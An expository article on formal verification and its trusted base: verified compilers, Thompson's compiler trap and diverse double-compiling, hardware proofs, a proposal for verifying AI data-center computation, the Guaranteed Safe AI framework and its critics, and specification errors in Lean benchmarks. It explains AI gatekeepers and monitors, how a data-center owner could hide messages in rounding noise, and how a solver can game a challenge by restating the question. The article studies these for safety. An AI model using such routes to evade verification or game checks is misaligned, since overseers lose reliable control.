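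Other languages can reuse a compiler's correctness proof. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) introduces a language for low-level programming that uses CakeML's verified back end, and presents a verified driver for an Ethernet card. The driver's proof relies on Viper, a tool based on SMT solvers, so the trusted base includes a solver instead of the compiler.

### Checking each compilation

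Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks the result of each run. It therefore works with mainstream compilers such as GCC. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein used it to extend seL4's proof from C code to the compiled kernel:

1. A decompiler turns each function's machine code into a mathematical function, and proves that the two agree under a formal model of the ARM processor.
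2. Another program translates the C version of the function into the same notation.
3. A third program finds matching points in the two versions and has SMT solvers prove that equal inputs lead to equal results. It handles loops by induction.

A failure at the third step does not mean that GCC made a mistake, because the solvers may simply have missed a proof.

Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues presented in 2021, checks optimizations in the compiler LLVM. It looks for an input on which the optimized code does something the original could not. For example, replacing (x × 2) / 2 with x is wrong for an 8-bit x of 200, because doubling gives 400, which wraps around to 144, and halving that gives 72. Alive2 follows loops for only a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss errors that appear later. It also stops at LLVM's intermediate language, before machine code. Its developers reported 47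 new bugs, but these limits make it better at finding bugs than at removing LLVM from the trusted base.

A more laborious option is to prove the theorem about the compiled bytes instead of the source. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small teaching operating system. One of its theorems says that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers interrupts, power failures and eight processor cores running at once. It does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one process cannot leak data to another.

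The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The Rocq development is about 1.6 million lines long, or roughly 180 lines per instruction. AI agents helped write it in 102 days, under detailed human direction. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor, which is part of the trusted base.

| Method | What it takes out | What the guarantee relies on instead | Extra work for a new program |
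|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The proved passes | Rocq, OCaml, the unproved first and last stages, a processor model | None |
| CakeML | The whole compiler | HOL4 and a processor model | None |
| Validation of seL4 | GCC and the linker | The validator, SMT solvers and a processor model | Run the validator and resolve any failures |
| Proof about xv6's bytes | GCC and the linker | Rocq and a model of the whole computer | A new proof |

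### Subverted compilers

An attacker can also tamper with a compiler. Ken Thompson described the classic method in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. A second change makes it insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. After that, compiling the clean source with the subverted compiler produces another subverted compiler, although no source code shows the changes.

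Neither reading the compiler's source nor proving something about it can reveal the trap. The attack also threatens proof assistants, since a subverted OCaml compiler could add a trap to Rocq's kernel.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test a suspect one. Let A be the suspect compiler's executable, S its published source code, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language.

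1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. A subverted compiler passes this test too, but the test confirms that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its instructions differ from A's because T generates code in its own way. But A and B should both be the program that S describes, so they should give the same output for the same input.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
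4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A and C match, A corresponds to its source, S. If A contains a trap that is not in S, nothing would cause T to put the trap into B, so C also lacks it and differs from A.

The argument makes several assumptions:

- T compiles S correctly and does not contain a matching trap. T may have other bugs, and may even be malicious toward other programs.
- The compiler described by S is deterministic. If it writes the date into its output, for example, C and A will differ without any attack.
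- S does not depend on anything the programming language leaves undefined, since T might handle that differently.
- The computers that run these steps, and the program that makes the final comparison, are honest.

A match also does not show that S itself is sound, so a trap written openly in the source would pass. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, with Intel's compiler as T, and showed that it exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. If the method is repeated with several different compilers as T, an attacker must have subverted all of them to avoid detection.

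Bootstrapping avoids the need for an existing compiler. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building software from source, announced a chain that starts from a program of 357 bytes. The program does little more than convert pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes, so a person can check it by hand against the processor's manual. It builds a slightly more capable assembler, and many stages later the chain produces a minimal C compiler, then an old version of GCC and finally a current one. Every stage after the first is readable source code. The chain still runs on an existing Linux kernel and an existing processor, and any ordinary bug in GCC's source will also be in the final compiler.

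### Joining software to a processor design

Proofs about machine code assume that the processor follows a formal model of its instructions. Lööw and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proof for Silver, a simple processor they designed. They described the circuit in HOL4, and a generator translated it into Verilog, a standard language for hardware designs. Each run of the generator also produces a theorem that the Verilog behaves like the HOL4 description.

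Lööw and colleagues combined proofs that a word-counting program meets its specification, that the machine code behaves as the program does, and that the circuit executes the machine code correctly. The final theorem guarantees that if memory starts with the right contents and the input is below about 5 MB, the circuit eventually stops, having printed the correct count unless it ran out of memory partway.

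Joining the layers exposed an error in CakeML's own theorem. Its assumptions, including those about the alignment of certain memory addresses, contradicted one another, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The developers fixed this easily, but they noticed it only when they tried to prove the assumptions for a real design.

Silver can also run the CakeML compiler. Compiling a one-line program takes about four hours on Silver and two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

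Andres Erbsen's doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, explains that the layers need a joint proof because verifying two neighboring components separately does not rule out bugs in how they interact. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) proves a single theorem in Rocq about a network-controlled light, covering the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a four-stage pipelined RISC-V processor. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, by Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, describes how the team replaced conventional parts with verified ones and showed that each verified part worked alongside the remaining conventional parts.

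*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies a later server, which changes one bit of its state when it receives an authenticated network message. The theorem covers all the installed software down to machine code and assumes that the processor is correct. Its statement mentions only machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves, so a reader can check what it claims without understanding the programming languages, compilers or tools behind it.

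These systems are tiny, and the hardware proofs cover only a design. For Silver, the trusted base still includes the commercial software that turns Verilog into a configuration for a programmable chip, the chip itself, its memory and the code that connects them. In the laboratory setup, it also includes a Python script that loads the memory, though a simpler device could replace the script. The theorem doesn't apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit or a factory makes a chip that differs from the design.

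An attacker could exploit that last gap. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, cites an attack in which researchers altered a chip by changing the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no gates and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

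### Small trusted devices for large models

Large AI models run on accelerators whose designs are secret and far more complex than Silver's. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, recommends against trying to build accelerators that rival countries could both trust. The draft concerns an agreement to restrain AI development, under which one country wants to check what another's data center computes. Its proposal works as follows:

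1. Simple devices on the data center's network links compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting country. The data center's owner keeps the traffic itself, and recomputes the hashes to make sure the devices are not leaking secrets.
2. The inspecting country later picks some hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data, and say which model and settings produced it, to a sealed facility inside the data center.
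3. A small trusted device checks the data against the hashes. It passes the inputs to a fast, untrusted accelerator but withholds the output that the owner claims.
4. The accelerator runs the model again, and the small device compares the result with the claim.
5. The owner, the inspecting country and a third party each have their own equipment for this. A verdict leaves the facility only if all three agree.

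If the accelerator were given the claimed output, it could return that output without computing anything. Withholding the output prevents this, but an accelerator with the same hidden fault as the owner's would still produce the same wrong answer, just as a compiler T with a matching trap would defeat diverse double-compiling.

The two countries need to jointly inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters that copy the light in a fiber and links that carry data one way. Each country trusts only its own small devices. As evidence that such devices can be small, Cankaya cites the research prototype TrustGuard. TrustGuard's "sentry" rechecks an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any output leaves the computer, and is written in 3,543 lines of hardware description code.

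This gives a different kind of guarantee from a proof. It applies after the fact, to claims about which computation took place, and it is statistical. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If one in a million is false, the chance is only 0.3 percent, although it rises to about 69 percent if they check 3,200 records every day for a year. The scheme therefore works well against a country that would have to cheat often to gain anything, but poorly against a single catastrophic use.

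The proposal requires trust in guards, sensors and shielding as well as the small devices, because the owner could otherwise bypass the network links by sending data through radio signals or power lines.

### Does rerunning a model give the same answer?

An exact comparison works only if rerunning a model gives the same numbers, and it often doesn't. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a chip kept three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Accelerators split long sums among many units, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

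If a checker accepted answers that are only close, the owner could hide messages or extra computation in the small differences and blame any mismatch on rounding.

Cankaya's reply is that most of this variation is not random. In experiments for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated runs on Nvidia chips gave identical results, bit for bit, once Cankaya fixed the conditions. An inspector needs a record of five things:

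- the model of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the work was divided among chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while a model is running, and recording it takes one number per step. The exception was code in which several units add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found such code only in some software for models with weights compressed to integers, and other software for the same model avoided it.

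An inspector sometimes needs the whole batch, which Cankaya also suggests recording, rather than just its size. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of software that turns text into lists of numbers. One 8-bit method gave results that varied by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch, because it set one scale for all the inputs. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) describes a small AI chip that avoids this problem, giving identical results for every batch size tested.

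The inspector doesn't need the same accelerator, because Cankaya wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In a test on one block of a model with 4 billion parameters, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. Emulation is slow, but the inspector only checks samples. Cankaya estimates that rechecking 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take at least 30 server processors.

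The rest of the software must also be repeatable. The devices in the proposal hash network packets, and an operating system may divide the same data into packets differently on each run. The owner must therefore store the traffic or use special networking software. Cankaya mentions a demonstration of such software that was unpublished when the draft appeared.

The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most leading models are of this kind. Three such models did give identical results when rerun on the chips themselves. Cankaya did not test training, where operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order are more common, though developers can replace these with deterministic versions.

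Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the rerunning. The owner would produce a cryptographic certificate that a given model produced a given output from a given input, and the inspecting country could check it without seeing the weights. zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single accelerator to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the certified output can differ slightly from what the accelerator produced. Proving the exact output would require emulating the accelerator's rounding inside the proof, and nobody yet knows how much computation that would add.

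## Why does the world model stay in the trusted base?

A proof checker can confirm that a safety claim follows from a world model, but not that the model fits the world. People can check the fit only by observing and measuring the world. Smaller kernels and verified compilers make other parts of the trusted base safer, but they don't make the world model more accurate. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage a wrong model can do, and they disagree about how well these would work for powerful AI.

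### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring several earlier research plans under one definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects;
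- a verifier, which shows how far the AI meets the specification within the world model.

Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let m be the world model. The specification assigns each pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, so a guarantee might have the form

ψ(π, m) ≥ 0.999.

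The real world does not appear in this formula. The definition also requires m to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but no checker can enforce this, because an effect the modelers forgot is not in the file. Adding data to the proof doesn't solve the problem. A checker could confirm that a model agrees with 10,000 measured walking speeds, but people would still have to trust the instrument and assume that the next person will resemble those measured.

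A verifier can examine the AI itself or act as a "gatekeeper" that verifies each output before letting it take effect. With a gatekeeper, nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. This answers one objection from the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model is far too large to verify. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches reality.

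### A robot and a runner

Suppose a hospital robot travels at 2 metres per second. It takes 0.5 seconds to detect a person and apply its brakes, which then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The specification is that the robot is never moving when it touches a person. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

The worst case is a person walking straight toward the robot:

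- During the delay, the robot travels 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre.
- Braking takes 1 second and another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre.
- In those 1.5 seconds, the person walks 2 × 1.5 = 3 metres.

The robot therefore needs 5 metres. Its designers make it stop whenever someone comes within 5.5 metres, and they prove that if nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second and nobody first appears closer than 5.5 metres, the robot never hits anyone.

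Now someone runs toward the robot at 5 metres per second. By the time the brakes engage, the gap has shrunk to 5.5 − 1 − 2.5 = 2 metres. About 0.3 seconds later the robot hits the runner while still moving at 1.4 metres per second.

If the hospital reruns the proof checker after the accident, the checker will accept the proof, and so would independent kernels. The theorem is still true, because it covers only people who move at 2 metres per second or less. If someone changed the limit to 5 metres per second, the proof would fail, because the robot would then need 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 metres. But a person has to learn that people run in hospitals and then make that change.

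The model contains other assumptions of this kind, such as how well the brakes work. On a wet floor where they work half as well, the robot would hit even a person walking at 2 metres per second.

### Ways to bound the model's error

| Method | What it could mean for the robot | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative over-approximation | Allow for people moving at up to 12.5 metres per second | The new limit, and that the model omits nothing relevant |
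| Sets or distributions of models | Allow for a range of probabilities that a person runs | That the range includes the true value |
| Small reviewed parts | Model the brakes, floor, sensors and people separately | Each part, and the assumptions that connect them |
| Run-time monitor | Measure people's speeds and react if someone runs | The sensors, the monitor, and enough warning |
| Claim about software only | Prove that the program orders a stop when the sensor reports someone within 5.5 metres | The models of the programming language and processor |

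An over-approximation includes everything that can happen, and possibly some things that cannot. The robot's model already over-approximates direction, because it allows for every path a person might take without predicting which one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behavior in general this way. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model can be accurate without being exact.

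But a cautious model can make a system useless. If the robot allows for people moving at 12.5 metres per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters, it has to stop whenever anyone is within 20.75 metres. It would hardly move in a busy corridor. Seshia and colleagues warn of a similar problem with self-driving cars, where an over-approximate model may produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Sometimes designers can change the system instead. If the robot's top speed were 0.5 metres per second, it would have to stop only when the same sprinter was within about 9.7 metres.

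Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a world model to return a set of probability distributions. This separates uncertainty that can be expressed as a probability from "Knightian" uncertainty, for which there is no reliable probability. For example, the hospital might know that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the people the robot meets are running, but not where in that range the true figure is. The verifier then has to use the worst value, 1 in 1,000.

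Small errors add up over time. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1/1,000 and 1,000 encounters, this is only 37 percent. To reach 99 percent, ε must be about 1/100,000. To be 95 percent confident that ε is that low, the hospital would have to observe about 300,000 independent encounters without a runner, and the estimate would hold only if people kept behaving the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. An attacker could also choose to run at the robot.

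Machine learning can estimate which of many candidate models best fits the data. More computing power can bring that estimate closer to the ideal answer, but it won't add runners to the models if every candidate leaves them out.

Another approach is to build the model from parts small enough for experts to review. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. At Level 3, experts audit every part of a causal model. At Level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A system can combine levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for people.

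Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who proposed "provably safe systems" in 2023, favor starting from physics. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 critique of such proposals, Omohundro argued that known physics covers everything relevant in everyday conditions. One commenter replied that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use approximations that suit one application, rely on measurements, and overbuild to allow for whatever the approximations miss. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect physical laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics alone.

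Omohundro's best example is bridges. Engineers have relied on tested design rules for decades, and Lean could check a proof that a new design follows them. That proof wouldn't show that the rules keep bridges standing, because the evidence for that comes from experience. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. World models can therefore become very reliable, but this takes time and failures to learn from.

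### Monitors that notice a broken assumption

Seshia and colleagues propose that designers identify assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. Their early work extracted such assumptions automatically in simple cases. If an assumption fails, the system can switch to a cautious backup controller. Switching off instead is not always safe, for instance in a moving car.

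A monitor helps only if it gives enough warning. The robot needs 9.5 metres to stop for someone running at 5 metres per second. The gap closes at 7 metres per second, so if the robot's sensors reach 12 metres, the monitor has (12 − 9.5) / 7, or about 0.36 seconds, to recognize the runner. If someone 6 metres away suddenly starts running, the robot can't stop in time. To rule this out, the designers would need a limit on how quickly people can speed up, which is another assumption about the world.

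Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex that makes verification easier. Before each step, the system checks whether the backup controller could still bring everything back to safety over the next few steps, and switches to the backup if it could not. This removes the need to prove that the advanced AI will always act safely. While the AI is in control, the world model has to be accurate only over a short period, but people must still trust the backup and the model that predicts when it can recover.

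*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops related programs called shields, which block unsafe actions even when observations arrive late. This removes the assumption that the controller always sees the current state of the world. The tests used simulated cars, so the results also depend on how well the simulator represents real traffic.

### Claims that need little physics

A claim about software alone needs no model of people. The robot's designers could prove that the program orders a stop whenever the sensor reports someone within 5.5 metres. That would remain true even when the robot hit the runner. McCann's proofs about AI agents also concern only software, since they cover which requests a runtime carries out rather than what happens afterward.

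In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance rover to show how little a formal guarantee may cover. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures in the rover's Mars landing software. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

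These limited claims are becoming much easier to prove. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests having neural networks write verified programs that people use in place of the networks. In Tegmark's tests, AI produced verified code for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

Some claims about software still require a model of other software. A commenter under Dickson's post gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server and accidentally triggers an unknown bug there. Proving that a program is memory-safe is feasible, but proving that the program will never harm any other system would require a model of all those systems, including their undiscovered bugs. Omohundro proposes protecting each system separately. Important infrastructure would reject any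 request from an AI that came without a proof that the request obeyed that infrastructure's rules. This makes the problem more manageable, but an AI could still do harm through systems without this protection.

### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software, but he does not expect strong guarantees about AI in the physical world any time soon. He argues that most of the serious threats are too complex to model.

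One of Dickson's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard, since mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

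Ammann replies that a guarantee needs only an upper limit on the danger. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so the machine could compare each of its proteins with the proteins on the surface of those cells and reject any sequence whose proteins might allow entry. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

With the reply, the model needs much less biology, but it still needs some. Someone must still show that the program never misses a protein that can open a way into a cell. Dickson also mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, which a model of viral entry would not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that cannot make certain known pathogens. If the claim is weakened to say only that the machine rejects every sequence on a fixed list,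 it is easier to prove and the proof needs no model of the body, but people must then trust the list.

Dickson also objects that engineers can estimate failure rates for physical systems but cannot offer guarantees. Ammann considers this a false choice, because a proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1 percent. Such a proof is stronger than an informal estimate because it covers every case in the model. But the probabilities that go into the model are usually estimates, so Dickson's objection still applies to them.

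They also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to speed up proofs, but not to provide good enough world models until superintelligence, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of models and find surprising counterexamples, while people review the results. AI agents have since written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which bears out their shared prediction about proofs. It is much weaker evidence about modeling, because a checker can immediately reject a bad proof but not a bad world model.

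A correct proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine in front of the user is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks checking this would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These could replace many inspections, but people would then have to trust that the hardware resists tampering.

Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write a model, but it isn't evidence that the model is accurate.

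The other argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one to work. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behavior may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability, which is why they suggest over-approximating human behavior.

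The two sides agree more than they appear to. Ammann does not expect guarantees for chatbots, or for cases where the result depends on what individual people do. She recommends the framework for areas that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The framework's value therefore depends largely on how many of the worst risks could be reduced by securing such systems.

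### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of this framework is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. When Dalrymple launched it in 2024, its aim was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped its success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

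In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team that would train specialized AI for this work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as explaining that general AI models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have selected any team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools.

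ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes and made cybersecurity its first priority. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than through an open chat interface. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann adds in the revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then she had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser.

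The change moves the programme toward claims that need less physics. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failure to model physical systems, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. Existing projects on physical systems could finish, and Ammann still hopes to return to areas such as energy and transport. But the change postpones the most informative test of whether Dickson is right.

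By mid-2026 the programme had produced some models of physical operations. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The main product, an open-source toolkit for teams of AI agents to write models and proofs, was still in development. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to verify security-critical software and for others to attack it.

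Ammann acknowledges in the plan that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The toolkit is therefore meant to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and to compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness.

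## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

People have to check that a specification says what was meant, because a proof can only connect one formal statement to another, and what someone meant is not a formal statement. Suppose a bank wants software that never lets a customer overdraw, and a programmer writes this as "the balance is never below zero". To prove that the formula matches what the bank wants, someone would first have to write what the bank wants as another formal specification, which people would also have to check. The bank may not even know precisely what it wants, since it may never have decided whether a pending payment counts.

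Human readers must therefore still answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?" Machines can help by searching for unintended consequences of a specification, but the specification may still contain an error if the search finds none.

### Kinds of error

| Error | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | "If the pressure is below 3 and above 5, the valve opens." | The premises can never hold, so the claim is true of any valve |
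| Too weak | "The output of the sorting program is in ascending order." | An empty list is in ascending order |
| Wrong definition | Fermat's Last Theorem, stated for numbers that include 0 | 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false |
| Misleading notation | "1 / 2 = 0" | Lean accepts this for whole numbers, where division rounds down, but a reader may think of fractions |

The Fermat example comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. An error like this wastes people's time, but nobody can prove the false statement. Errors that make a statement vacuous or weak are more dangerous because the statement can still be proved.

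A theorem can also assume its own conclusion. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) labels every entry by how much it proves. Twenty entries prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In eleven of them, the definition of the theorem's object includes the textbook conclusion. This is like defining a "fair market" as one in which a certain price formula holds, and then proving that the formula holds in every fair market. Three more take the difficult step as a hypothesis.

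Notation can mislead even a careful reader. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) named this problem after Pollack. The test is whether a proof assistant can correctly read back the formulas it displays. By default, Lean displays the false claim that the fraction ½ equals 0 as `1 / 2 = 0`. When that text is pasted back in, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and reads a different, true claim. As with cake_lpr's printer and reader, matching errors can cancel out, so a system that swapped "true" and "false" when both displaying and reading formulas would pass the test.

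### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program in Lean like this:

```
def Correct (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Ascending (sort xs)
```

`Ascending` means that no number in the list is smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes a line or two, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

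The programmer can add requirements, but several plausible ones still let a useless program through. The last column shows what such a program could return for the list 3, 1, 3.

| Requirements so far | A program that meets them | Output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return nothing | (empty) |
| It also has as many numbers as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
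| Every number in it also occurs in the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every number in the input also occurs in it | List each number once, then add copies of the smallest to fill the gaps | 1, 1, 3 |
| Every number occurs equally often in both | Only a real sorting program | 1, 3, 3 |

With the last requirement, each input has exactly one acceptable output, and the programmer can prove this in Lean. The proof shows that the specification leaves no room for cheating, but not that the specification is right. If the customer wanted descending order, the only output the specification accepts would be wrong.

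The programmer must also know what the lists are for. If they contain customers to be sorted by age, the requirements allow two customers aged 40 to appear in either order. They also set no limit on how long the program may take. Whether the order matters and how much time is acceptable depend on the business.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Benchmarks for theorem-proving AI provide some evidence, because each pairs many formal statements with the informal problems they are supposed to express. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five widely used Lean benchmarks using programs written to find risky patterns. One program looks for divisions, because Lean defines 2 / 0 as 0 instead of reporting an error. It tries to prove that each divisor cannot be zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs look for premises that contradict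 one another, values that make a statement false, and subtractions such as 2 − 3, which is 0 for Lean's natural numbers.

These programs produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the benchmarks. The versions contain 10,318 problems, but many are duplicates, so dividing findings by problems would not give an error rate. Many findings are also false alarms. On the benchmark ProverBench, an AI filter removed 35 percent of them without losing any confirmed error.

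The programs certified 398 of the findings, for example by producing a counterexample. More than half of these, 208, are in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. Most of those 208 probably come from the benchmark's 199 flagged uses of axioms. If a file states a problem as an axiom, a solver can cite the axiom as its proof. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, may be more typical, with 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5 percent of its statements have a certified finding. The true error rate could be much higher, because these programs cannot check whether a statement matches the informal problem.

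Several errors needed a human reader or an unexpected proof to expose them:

- A problem in CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a repeating pattern. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period. That included 0, and moving a pattern by 0 places never changes it, so no pattern met the condition and the theorem was vacuous.
- A ProofNet exercise about vector spaces omitted the condition that the space has finitely many dimensions.
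- A ProverBench problem was wrong before anyone formalized it. It gave the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. For the solution x = 1, y = 4, the left side is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u.
- An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 in a collection of Paul Erdős's questions, but only because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

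Such errors change benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two AI provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. On ProofNet, however, the provers scored lower on a human-corrected version that repairs many weak statements.

A formal statement may also be correct but express a different theorem from the one announced. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so anyone misled by "checked in Lean" had misunderstood what Lean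 checked. *ProofVMM* (2026), which presents a method for auditing Lean proofs, describes a similar case on an online platform, where a contribution contained 21 theorems that Lean's kernel had accepted. None of them supported the target theorem, which was still unproved.

### An answer that restates the question

Some challenges ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, the recipient may want to know whether a conjecture is true:

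```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : Conjecture ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The solver should replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`, and the second with a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. But the solver can define `Answer` as `Conjecture`. The theorem then becomes "the conjecture is true if and only if the conjecture is true", which takes one step to prove.

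Lean's documentation for Comparator gives this example with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. Comparator confirms that the solver's definition has the right name and type and uses no forbidden axioms. A definition that only restates the question passes these checks, so the documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, for every challenge of this kind.

In January 2026 a user in the Zulip Chat Archive proposed that the author of a challenge could supply that check as a small program. The program might require the answer to be a literal number, such as 38, so that a solver couldn't answer "What is the largest number with this property?" with "the largest number with this property".

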